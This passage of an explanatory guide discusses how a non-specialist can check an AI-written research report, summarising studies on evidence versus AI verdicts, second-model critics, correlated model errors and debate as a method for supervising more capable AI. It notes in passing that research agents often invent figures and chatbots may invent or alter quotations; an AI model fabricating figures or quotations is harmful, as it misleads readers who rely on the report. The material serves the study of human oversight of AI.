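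The official probably needs someone more specialised than "a chemist". In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that experts checked more slowly and less reliably when a report was even slightly outside their specialty. People who trained language models by reinforcement learning often struggled with a report on language models that look up documents. People who had moved on from a topic were less familiar with its recent literature, and senior researchers often knew fine details less well than current PhD students did. Adding a second person from a neighbouring specialty helped little, because they tended to defer to the first. The pilot's observations have no published figures, but they suggest asking what someone has worked on in the past few years before asking about their title.

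The best person to check the chloramine claim would be someone who has recently published on disinfection by-products in groundwater. Researchers who have written a recent review are a good place to start, and a doctoral student in the same group may charge less and be better informed. If the council is also worried about lead, that question may need a specialist in pipe corrosion.

### Asking what is missing

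Checking individual claims can't reveal what the report left out. AI checkers can miss omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through various AI reviewers. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the same papers, so experts might have missed these deletions too, but the result shows that expert help would be most valuable for finding omissions.

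The official should therefore keep the last part of the consultation for an open question, such as "What would you expect a report on this decision to cover that this one doesn't?" It may be even better to ask the chemist, before any of the briefs, what a town should consider when it changes disinfectant, and then compare the answer with the report's headings. A chemist who hasn't seen the report can't be influenced by its choice of topics, and might mention lead within the first few minutes.

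## Evidence or verdict: experiments on what helps people catch errors

The AI checkers in the DeepFact study gave the specialists a verdict, the reasons for it and the evidence together, so the results can't show which of these helped. The question matters even more for newcomers, who have less knowledge to protect them from over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Several experiments compared different kinds of help for non-specialists. In three of them, people missed more errors when an AI suggested an answer or argued for one.

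### Articles, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to judge answers that an AI model had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers on points such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to make up plausible but incorrect ones. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut their raids on the nests of capercaillies, a kind of grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

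The participants worked in three groups of 54. One group could read and search the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw only an AI model's explanation of the answer.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Answers judged correctly | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% | 45.8 s |
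| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% | 33.0 s |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% | 25.4 s |

Since 70% of the answers were right, people should have accepted about 70% of them. The group with explanations accepted far more, but its overall accuracy was only slightly lower. The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

The two columns marked "about", which are calculated from the columns before them, show how both can be true. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers they accepted. Because 70% of the answers were right, the acceptance rate is 0.7*r* + 0.3*w* and the accuracy is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*). Subtracting the second from the first and solving for *w* gives *w* = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy)/0.6. For the group with explanations, *w* is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808)/0.6,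 or about 60%, so they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy held up because most answers were right and they hardly ever rejected a right one. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the group with explanations did significantly worse than both others.

Suppose 60 of the 200 claims in the town official's report were wrong. At these rates, the official would accept about 36 of the wrong claims when shown explanations, 16 when shown the full sources and 12 when shown passages. With passages, the official would also reject about 22 of the 140 true claims, compared with 13 with the full sources. Rejecting a true claim usually means doing one more search, while accepting a false one can leave the town paying for a new treatment system, so passages may be the better choice despite their slightly lower overall score.

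However, the experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Sometimes the model still explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations, which may account for some of the errors that this group caught. A model with neutral instructions would probably mislead people less often. But a newcomer who asks an agent to explain a sentence in its own report is making much the same request as the researchers did, and is likely to get a defence of the sentence.

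People got no warning from how they felt. All three groups were equally confident in their judgements, averaging just over 4 on a five-point scale. The people who saw explanations did not trust them more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they did trust the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, while the article group rated it 4.1 and the passage group 4.3.

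When the answer was a single fact, such as a place or a technology, the three kinds of help led to similar accuracy. When it was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, but it makes sense, because three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on.

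### When the evidence is one click away

Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had not opened the help, so their results describe only people who looked at it. Many readers don't open such help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people opened the links an AI system provided only 10% to 28% of the time.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim appeared on the same screen as an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

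With the documents a click away, 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used a wrong verdict. The rate was 39% with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. An explanation may therefore do less harm when the evidence is beside it. But people who had explanations were less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57%, compared with 83% for those without), and people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts overall.

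Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the documents' publishers, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Several treated statistics as a sign of credibility. This habit is risky for a newcomer, because research agents often invent exact figures.

### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested more kinds of help on a task closer to checking a report. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

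The AI checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Software makes sure every quotation matches the search results word for word. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

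The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the checker, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

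Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people who were checking the uncertain sentences. They ran ten groups in parallel, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the checker's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The table shows individual accuracy for three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong | All 280 sentences |
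|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the checker's own accuracy of 60.5%. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the checker was right, but much worse than people working alone when it was wrong. Only search results with quotations raised accuracy when the checker was right without lowering it when the checker was wrong. Search results alone made almost no difference, so selecting the relevant quotations seems to have been what helped.

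The evidence for the improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% is weaker than it looks. Its *p*-value is 0.023, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help. If those comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one *p*-value that low almost one time in five. There is much stronger evidence that showing reasoning and verdicts did harm on sentences the checker got wrong (*p* < 0.001).

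Paying people for accuracy did not remove the harm. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgements were right. With the bonus, people without help did somewhat better on the sentences that had fooled the checker, but people who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than people without help.

### Why the benefit faded

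In a further round, Jain and colleagues gave people the search results and quotations for the uncertain sentences and took a majority vote. Combined with the checker's verdicts on the rest, the votes were 91.3% accurate overall, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. The two-point gain may reflect practice as well as the evidence, because the unassisted judgements came from the first round of the study and the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before.

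The final round compared practised people with and without help at the same time. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Combining their majority votes with the checker's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence. Practice may therefore explain much of the earlier gain.

The benefit probably faded because people who have learned to search well can find the same evidence themselves. But they could still be misled. On the uncertain sentences, practised people were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% when they saw the checker's full output, including its confidence. An official checking a first report is probably more like the participants in the early rounds, for whom the evidence seemed to help. After a few reports, the quotations may save less effort, but there is still reason to avoid the verdict.

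### Suggested answers

A larger follow-up, also led by Jain, tested other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts or cultural knowledge. Others asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task or which of two replies a user had preferred.

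The follow-up tested two forms of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Three people judged each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted.

Overall, accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But people with help were much less accurate on the questions that the models had got wrong when answering by themselves. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggested answers. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions. People with help did better on questions the models had answered correctly, which kept the overall averages close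 together.

For someone checking a report, the number of errors people corrected matters more than their average performance, because the report already contains the AI's answer and a check is useful only where that answer is wrong. With help, people corrected around 40% fewer errors.

Offering several answers did not solve the problem, even though people could not see which one Sonnet favoured. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about users' preferences.

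Partial answers could also mislead people. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain producer. One of the three people without help found the correct answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. The three people given smaller questions each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director. Gemini's own final answer was correct, but this form of help did not show it.

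Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random. Some groups were also small. All the unassisted judgements about the robot came from only 11 people, compared with 43 for the version with smaller questions. Differences between the people could therefore explain some of the results, though a drop of about 15 percentage points with both forms of help is hard to dismiss.

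Suggestions did help with some tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, which drew on laws and medical sources. People without help did badly on these questions. A newcomer who can't find or understand any evidence may likewise do better by accepting an AI's answer than by guessing, but they won't have checked the answer.

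### Why the two studies differ

Jain's two studies seem to disagree about whether people and AI do better together. The table shows the main differences between them.

| | Jain and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a sentence is accurate | Eight sets of questions, from facts to deception |
| AI helper could search the web | Yes | No |
| Help shown to people | Nine forms, including evidence without a verdict | Suggested answers, or smaller questions with some answers filled in |
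| Measure of AI confidence | Agreement among up to 50 runs | Several, including stated confidence and agreement among five answers |
| Rule for when to use people's answers | Chosen on the same sentences that tested it | Tested on new questions |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the form of help they tested. The follow-up never gave people evidence without the AI's answers, so it does not contradict the first study's result for search results and quotations. The studies agree where they tested similar kinds of help. In the first study, reasoning and verdicts made people worse at catching the checker's errors, and suggested answers with reasons apparently did the same in the follow-up.

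Access to search also mattered in the follow-up, where some questions required people to look up facts on the web. Their accuracy on these fell by 26.3 percentage points when they saw Sonnet's suggested answers, which it had produced without searching. Seeing three plausible names with reasons may have led people to choose one instead of looking further. But search can't explain the whole difference, because people also corrected fewer errors on tasks that needed no search. For instance, when a robot's detailed plan was unsafe, people recognised this 89.7% of the time without help and 81.2% of the time with suggested answers.

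The studies also differ on whether an AI's confidence can show when to rely on people instead. In the follow-up, a perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the people's would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures, models and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

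The confidence scores did not identify errors well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%, where chance is 50%. The first study used a measure that followed accuracy more closely, and people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. The gain measured in that study may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

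Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also got a disappointing result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which came between the two studies. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of their test questions correctly, and replacing its answers with people's when its confidence was low raised this to only 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where it was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions.

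The official can still ask an AI the same narrow question in several new conversations. The claim needs checking if the answers differ, but it may need checking just as much if they agree, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Asking for the passage

The official can put these results into practice by asking an AI for evidence and leaving its opinion until later. For the sentence about chloramine, the official could attach Halvorsen's paper and write:

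> List every passage that reports how trihalomethane levels changed after a switch to chloramine. Quote each passage exactly, with its page number, and include results that disagree with each other. Do not say which result is right.

The request leaves out the 60% figure because an AI given that number may look only for places where it appears and miss the sentence that reports an average fall of 25%.

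The official should then search the paper for each quotation. In the experiments by Irons and colleagues and Jain and colleagues, software took the passages directly from the text or checked that they matched it, but an ordinary chatbot may shorten a quotation, join two together or invent one.

### Recording a judgement first

The official should write down the result of the support check, with the passage that settles it, before asking for the AI's opinion. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they see advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions of the method failed, especially with people who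 don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The specialists in the DeepFact study recorded their own verdicts before they saw the first AI checker's objections, and they resisted most of the wrong ones. No group saw the objections first, so recording a verdict beforehand may not be why they resisted. Still, writing down a verdict takes only a few seconds and gives the official something to compare with the AI's answer. If the two differ, the official should change the verdict only because of a passage or fact they can find in a source, not because the AI's reasoning sounds better.

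Explanations can help at this stage, but according to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that points to a table on page 12 meets that condition because the official can look at the table. But the official would need a chemist to judge a general account of how chloramine reacts with organic matter.

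### Opening the full source

A few passages are usually enough to check a single fact, such as the year of a study or the number of towns in it. When a claim combines several findings, the official should open the full source. The sentence about chloramine is such a claim, because it combines a result from Halvorsen's paper with the town's own water readings and the legal limit. A passage reporting a fall that averaged 25% and reached 60% in August could be accurate but omit that every plant in the study treated river water. That detail is in the description of the methods ten pages earlier, which an AI asked for results on trihalomethanes might never return.

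In a long paper, the official can start with the abstract, methods, main results and limitations, then search for words that describe the town's situation, such as "groundwater". If the claim draws on several papers, the official has to do this for each one and check that they all measured the same thing.

If the source publishes its data, charting it can help you check a summary. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool with AI checks, a searchable table and a chart builder. Some began with the AI and others with the data, but they checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts. The study was exploratory and did not show that charts made people more accurate. Still, if Halvorsen had published monthly readings, a chart would show that the fall reached 60% only in August.

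## A second model as critic: planted errors, shared mistakes and debate

After writing down a verdict on a claim, the official can ask another AI model to look for errors in the report. The second model may catch the first one's errors if the two have different weaknesses, but if they share a mistake, their agreement will make the official more confident in a false claim.

### Two reviews of the same document

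In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this with 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of computer code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. The five were a factual mistake, an internal contradiction, a missing part, missing context and a failure to say how to recover when something goes wrong.

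Song ran 900 sessions in which a model reviewed documents written by Claude. The reviewer was Claude itself in some sessions and a model from OpenAI or Google in the rest. Software then compared each reviewer's objections with the list of 150 planted errors. The table shows the results when reviewers saw only the document, in a new conversation.

| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
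| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by each model | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The two models found partly different errors. Both found 35 of the same errors, Claude alone found another 21, and GPT-5.4 alone found another 29. One review by each model found 14 percentage points more errors than two reviews by Claude, a statistically significant difference. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

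The quality of the second model matters. In an average review, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, found only about 20% of the planted errors, while Claude in a new conversation found 27% and GPT-5.4 found 38%. On the tutorials, which most resemble a research report, every set-up with an outside model scored higher than every set-up with Claude. On code, Claude in a new conversation did best.

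Claude found about as many errors when it reviewed a document in the conversation where it had written it as when it used a new conversation, which weakens the case for starting a new one. When Song asked for another review in that same conversation, the share of planted errors Claude found fell from 28% to 23%, and a larger share of its objections matched no planted error. Repeatedly asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check a report.

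Song's study doesn't support much more than this, because it has only one author and its results varied considerably between runs. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison in the table uses the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, a mixed pair matched 45% to 57% of the errors and a pair of Claude reviews matched 30% to 43%, so mixed pairs always matched more, though the size of the gap varied.

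The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The software gave credit partly for words that an objection shared with the Korean description of the error, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The study is enough to justify using a capable model from another company for a second review, since that costs no more than using the same model twice. It does not show what share of a research report's errors the official would find this way.

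### Objections that are wrong

About 70% of GPT-5.4's objections matched no planted error. Some may have identified real flaws that Claude had introduced by accident, but Song did not check whether they had. Others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Of the 1,995 unmatched objections from outside models, a keyword search attributed 187 to such gaps, and 136 of those were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A model that finished training before a product came out may assume the product is made up.

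A high severity label doesn't establish that an objection is correct, either. The outside models marked 70% of their correct objections as major or critical, but also 55% of the unmatched ones.

Giving the critic the source can prevent some of these mistakes. In an experiment in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two AI judges decided whether to accept new facts. When the true facts came with a source, one judge accepted 99% of them and the other accepted 65%. Without a source, both judges rejected all the true facts. If the town official asks a model whether a drinking-water rule from last month exists and doesn't attach the rule, a "no" may mean only that the rule wasn't in the model's training data.

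### When two checkers make the same mistake

Agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same claims. Suppose that 50 of the 200 claims in the official's report are false, and that two AI checkers each correctly judge 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. The table shows the results if their errors are independent (a correlation of 0) and if the correlation is 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the checkers are always wrong about the same claims.

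| Claims | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| False, and both checkers accept | 2 | 6 |
| False, and one checker accepts | 16 | 8 |
| False, and both checkers reject | 32 | 36 |
| True, and both checkers accept | 96 | 108 |
| True, and one checker accepts | 48 | 24 |
| True, and both checkers reject | 6 | 18 |

One checker alone would accept 10 of the 50 false claims. An independent second checker would object to 8 of those 10, but a correlated one would object to only 4. The official would not see this difference, and the correlated checkers would look more reassuring because they would agree on 168 of the 200 claims, compared with 136 for the independent checkers.

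Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula behind the first row. If the checkers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both shares at 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, or 6 of the 50 false claims.

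Real models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

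Choosing a model from a different company helped only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A different brand name also doesn't prove that the underlying model is different. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

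Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of model families more directly, using 15 openly available models to judge whether statements were true. For this comparison, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of using its written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

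The formula shows why the benefit was so small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share that gets past both to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second checker that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers that share to 6.3%. If the official has to choose between a strong model from the same company and a weak one from another, the strong one is probably the better critic.

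A weak critic also rejects some correct answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that it underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. It overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

These experiments used quiz questions and short statements, and many of the models are now old. The correlation might be lower when both models can check a claim against an attached paper. It might be higher when one model checks another's writing, as Gorbett and colleagues point out. In their tests, neither model had written the statements.

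Adding more models helps little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent voters would. If an official asks nine chatbots about the 60% figure and all nine approve it, that is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions. A person with the source open may add more than another model would. In the first of Jain and colleagues' experiments, people did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

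One of Gorbett and colleagues' methods can expose some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. They presented each statement along with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that labels both true must be wrong about one. The official could ask in one conversation whether Halvorsen's results show an average fall of at least 47%, and in another whether they show one below 47%. If the model answers yes to both, the official can't rely on its verdict on this claim.

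Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the models' written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. For the rest, the models' agreement looked the same as agreement on a true statement.

### Asking whether the work is good

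Models are not dependable judges of research quality, even in a field their makers know well, so a newcomer can't rely on the second model's answer to a broader question, such as whether the report is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could tell which one experienced researchers had preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test leaves out close calls, using only 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%.

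With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people is rough too. The 77% comes from comparing scores that different researchers gave to each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models apparently had no web search. More time and better tools might have helped both the researchers and the models.

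Judging a proposal means predicting which research will be useful, which is harder than judging a finished report on water treatment. Still, the results are a good reason to ask the critic to point out specific errors. If the critic writes that page 7 of Halvorsen's paper gives 25%, the official can turn to that page and check, but has no similar way to check a remark that the report is "thorough and well balanced".

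### Two advocates instead of one

A critic that looks only for errors gives only one side of the argument. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers developed this method so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A newcomer checking an AI-written report is in a similar position.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). They divided each subject into ten narrower points and wrote one true and one false statement for each.

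Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither could see what the other was writing in the same turn. Afterwards, participants chose again.

Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. They had it argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after.

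| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. The 41.3% does not measure how much ordinary readers know, because the researchers chose participants so that about half of each group began with a false general belief about the subject. Someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed, for example, was likely to choose the false statement about American policy towards them.

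With two statements to choose from, guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The debate moved people from worse than guessing to slightly better. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final score could be due to lucky guessing.

Part of the gain may also be a rebound from an unusually low start. The group with a single advocate had the same balance of beliefs but started ten points higher, and no group answered twice without reading anything in between. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be chance in groups of this size. The experiment gives some support for hearing both sides, but it does not show that a newcomer who reads a debate will usually reach the right answer.

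In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw only an AI explanation were also, in effect, listening to a single advocate, and they accepted most of the wrong answers. A reader who hears one side has little to compare it with. When two sides disagree about what a paper found, the reader at least learns which passage to look for.

After a debate, people's more confident answers were more often correct. Among everyone who had read a debate on the question, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61.3% of answers were correct. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were correct. The official could treat low confidence as a reason to send the claim to a chemist, but even with high confidence, about one answer in four would be wrong.

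Combining several people's answers also seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Group discussion afterwards didn't improve individual accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%. If two colleagues at the town hall can help, they should read both arguments and write down their answers before any discussion.

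### Letting an AI decide who won

Having a third model read the debate and pick the winner would save time, but the results for AI judges are too mixed to recommend it. In Carro and colleagues' tests of models with no instructions about what to believe, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models often gave the right answer before reading anything, so the debate could change more right answers to wrong ones than it could with people.

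Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Judges tended to move towards the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while in panels of different models the reverse was true.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of the five model combinations they tested. In those three, the judge approved about 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones.

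The critic helped in the three combinations where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the objections, treating them as testimony to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and a program could test every solution, which isn't possible for most claims in a report. But a person can also accept objections without checking them, as when an official reads "the paper does not support this" and crosses out the sentence without opening the paper.

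Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the official can stop after one case for the claim and one against it.

### Earlier debate experiments

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, already had a mixed record before 2026. According to Carro and colleagues' history of the field, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not see in full. A year later, Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not read, and got better results than with a single advocate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker AI judges that also could not read the text.

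Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested AI judges that had the same information as the debaters. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues conclude from such results that some of the earlier gains came from showing the judge hidden evidence, not from better reasoning about it.

The official can open Halvorsen's paper but probably won't read all of it, which leaves much of it hidden in practice. If two advocates have to quote the paper, they may bring up the paragraph about river water that the official would otherwise have missed. If they argued about chemistry without quoting anything, the official would have to decide which model sounded more expert.

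### True statements that mislead

A selection of accurate quotations can still mislead. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accepted unsupported claims after reading a selection of truthful fragments. This happened more than half the time even when several models voted or another model reviewed the evidence.

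*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves a related result for a mathematical model of debate. A debater can make statements accurate enough to survive cross-examination, and the debate can reach the right verdict, while the choice of statements still shapes what the judge believes about something else. For instance, two models might correctly settle how far chloramine lowers trihalomethanes, but one of them might choose examples that leave the official thinking that switching is cheap. The official should draw a conclusion only about the question the models debated, and check any other belief formed during the debate as a separate claim.

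### Getting a useful critique

The steps below combine these findings. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others.

1. Open a new conversation with a strong model from a different company than the one that made the research agent. If the product's help pages name the model it runs on, make sure it isn't the same one.
2. Attach the part of the report that contains the claim, together with the full text of the sources it cites. A link is not enough, because the model may fail to open it and answer from memory. The original question can stay out, since it made almost no difference to how many errors GPT-5.4 found in Song's test.
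3. Work through one key claim at a time, or a few closely related ones. DeepFact's AI checker was more accurate with single claims than with groups of ten.
4. Ask for specific errors with quotations, without asking for a score or a general opinion.
5. In two more new conversations, ask for the best case for the claim and the best case against it. Give both the same sources and the same word limit.
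6. Look up every quotation in the source before changing anything in the report.

For the fourth step, the official could write:

> The attached section cites the attached paper. List each specific error in the section. For each one, quote the sentence from the section and the passage from the paper that contradicts it, with a page number. Use a separate list for doubts that no passage can settle. If you find no errors, write "none found".

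Without the last sentence, a model told to list errors may produce weak ones to fill the list. The separate list of doubts separates questions for a chemist from mistakes the official can confirm alone.

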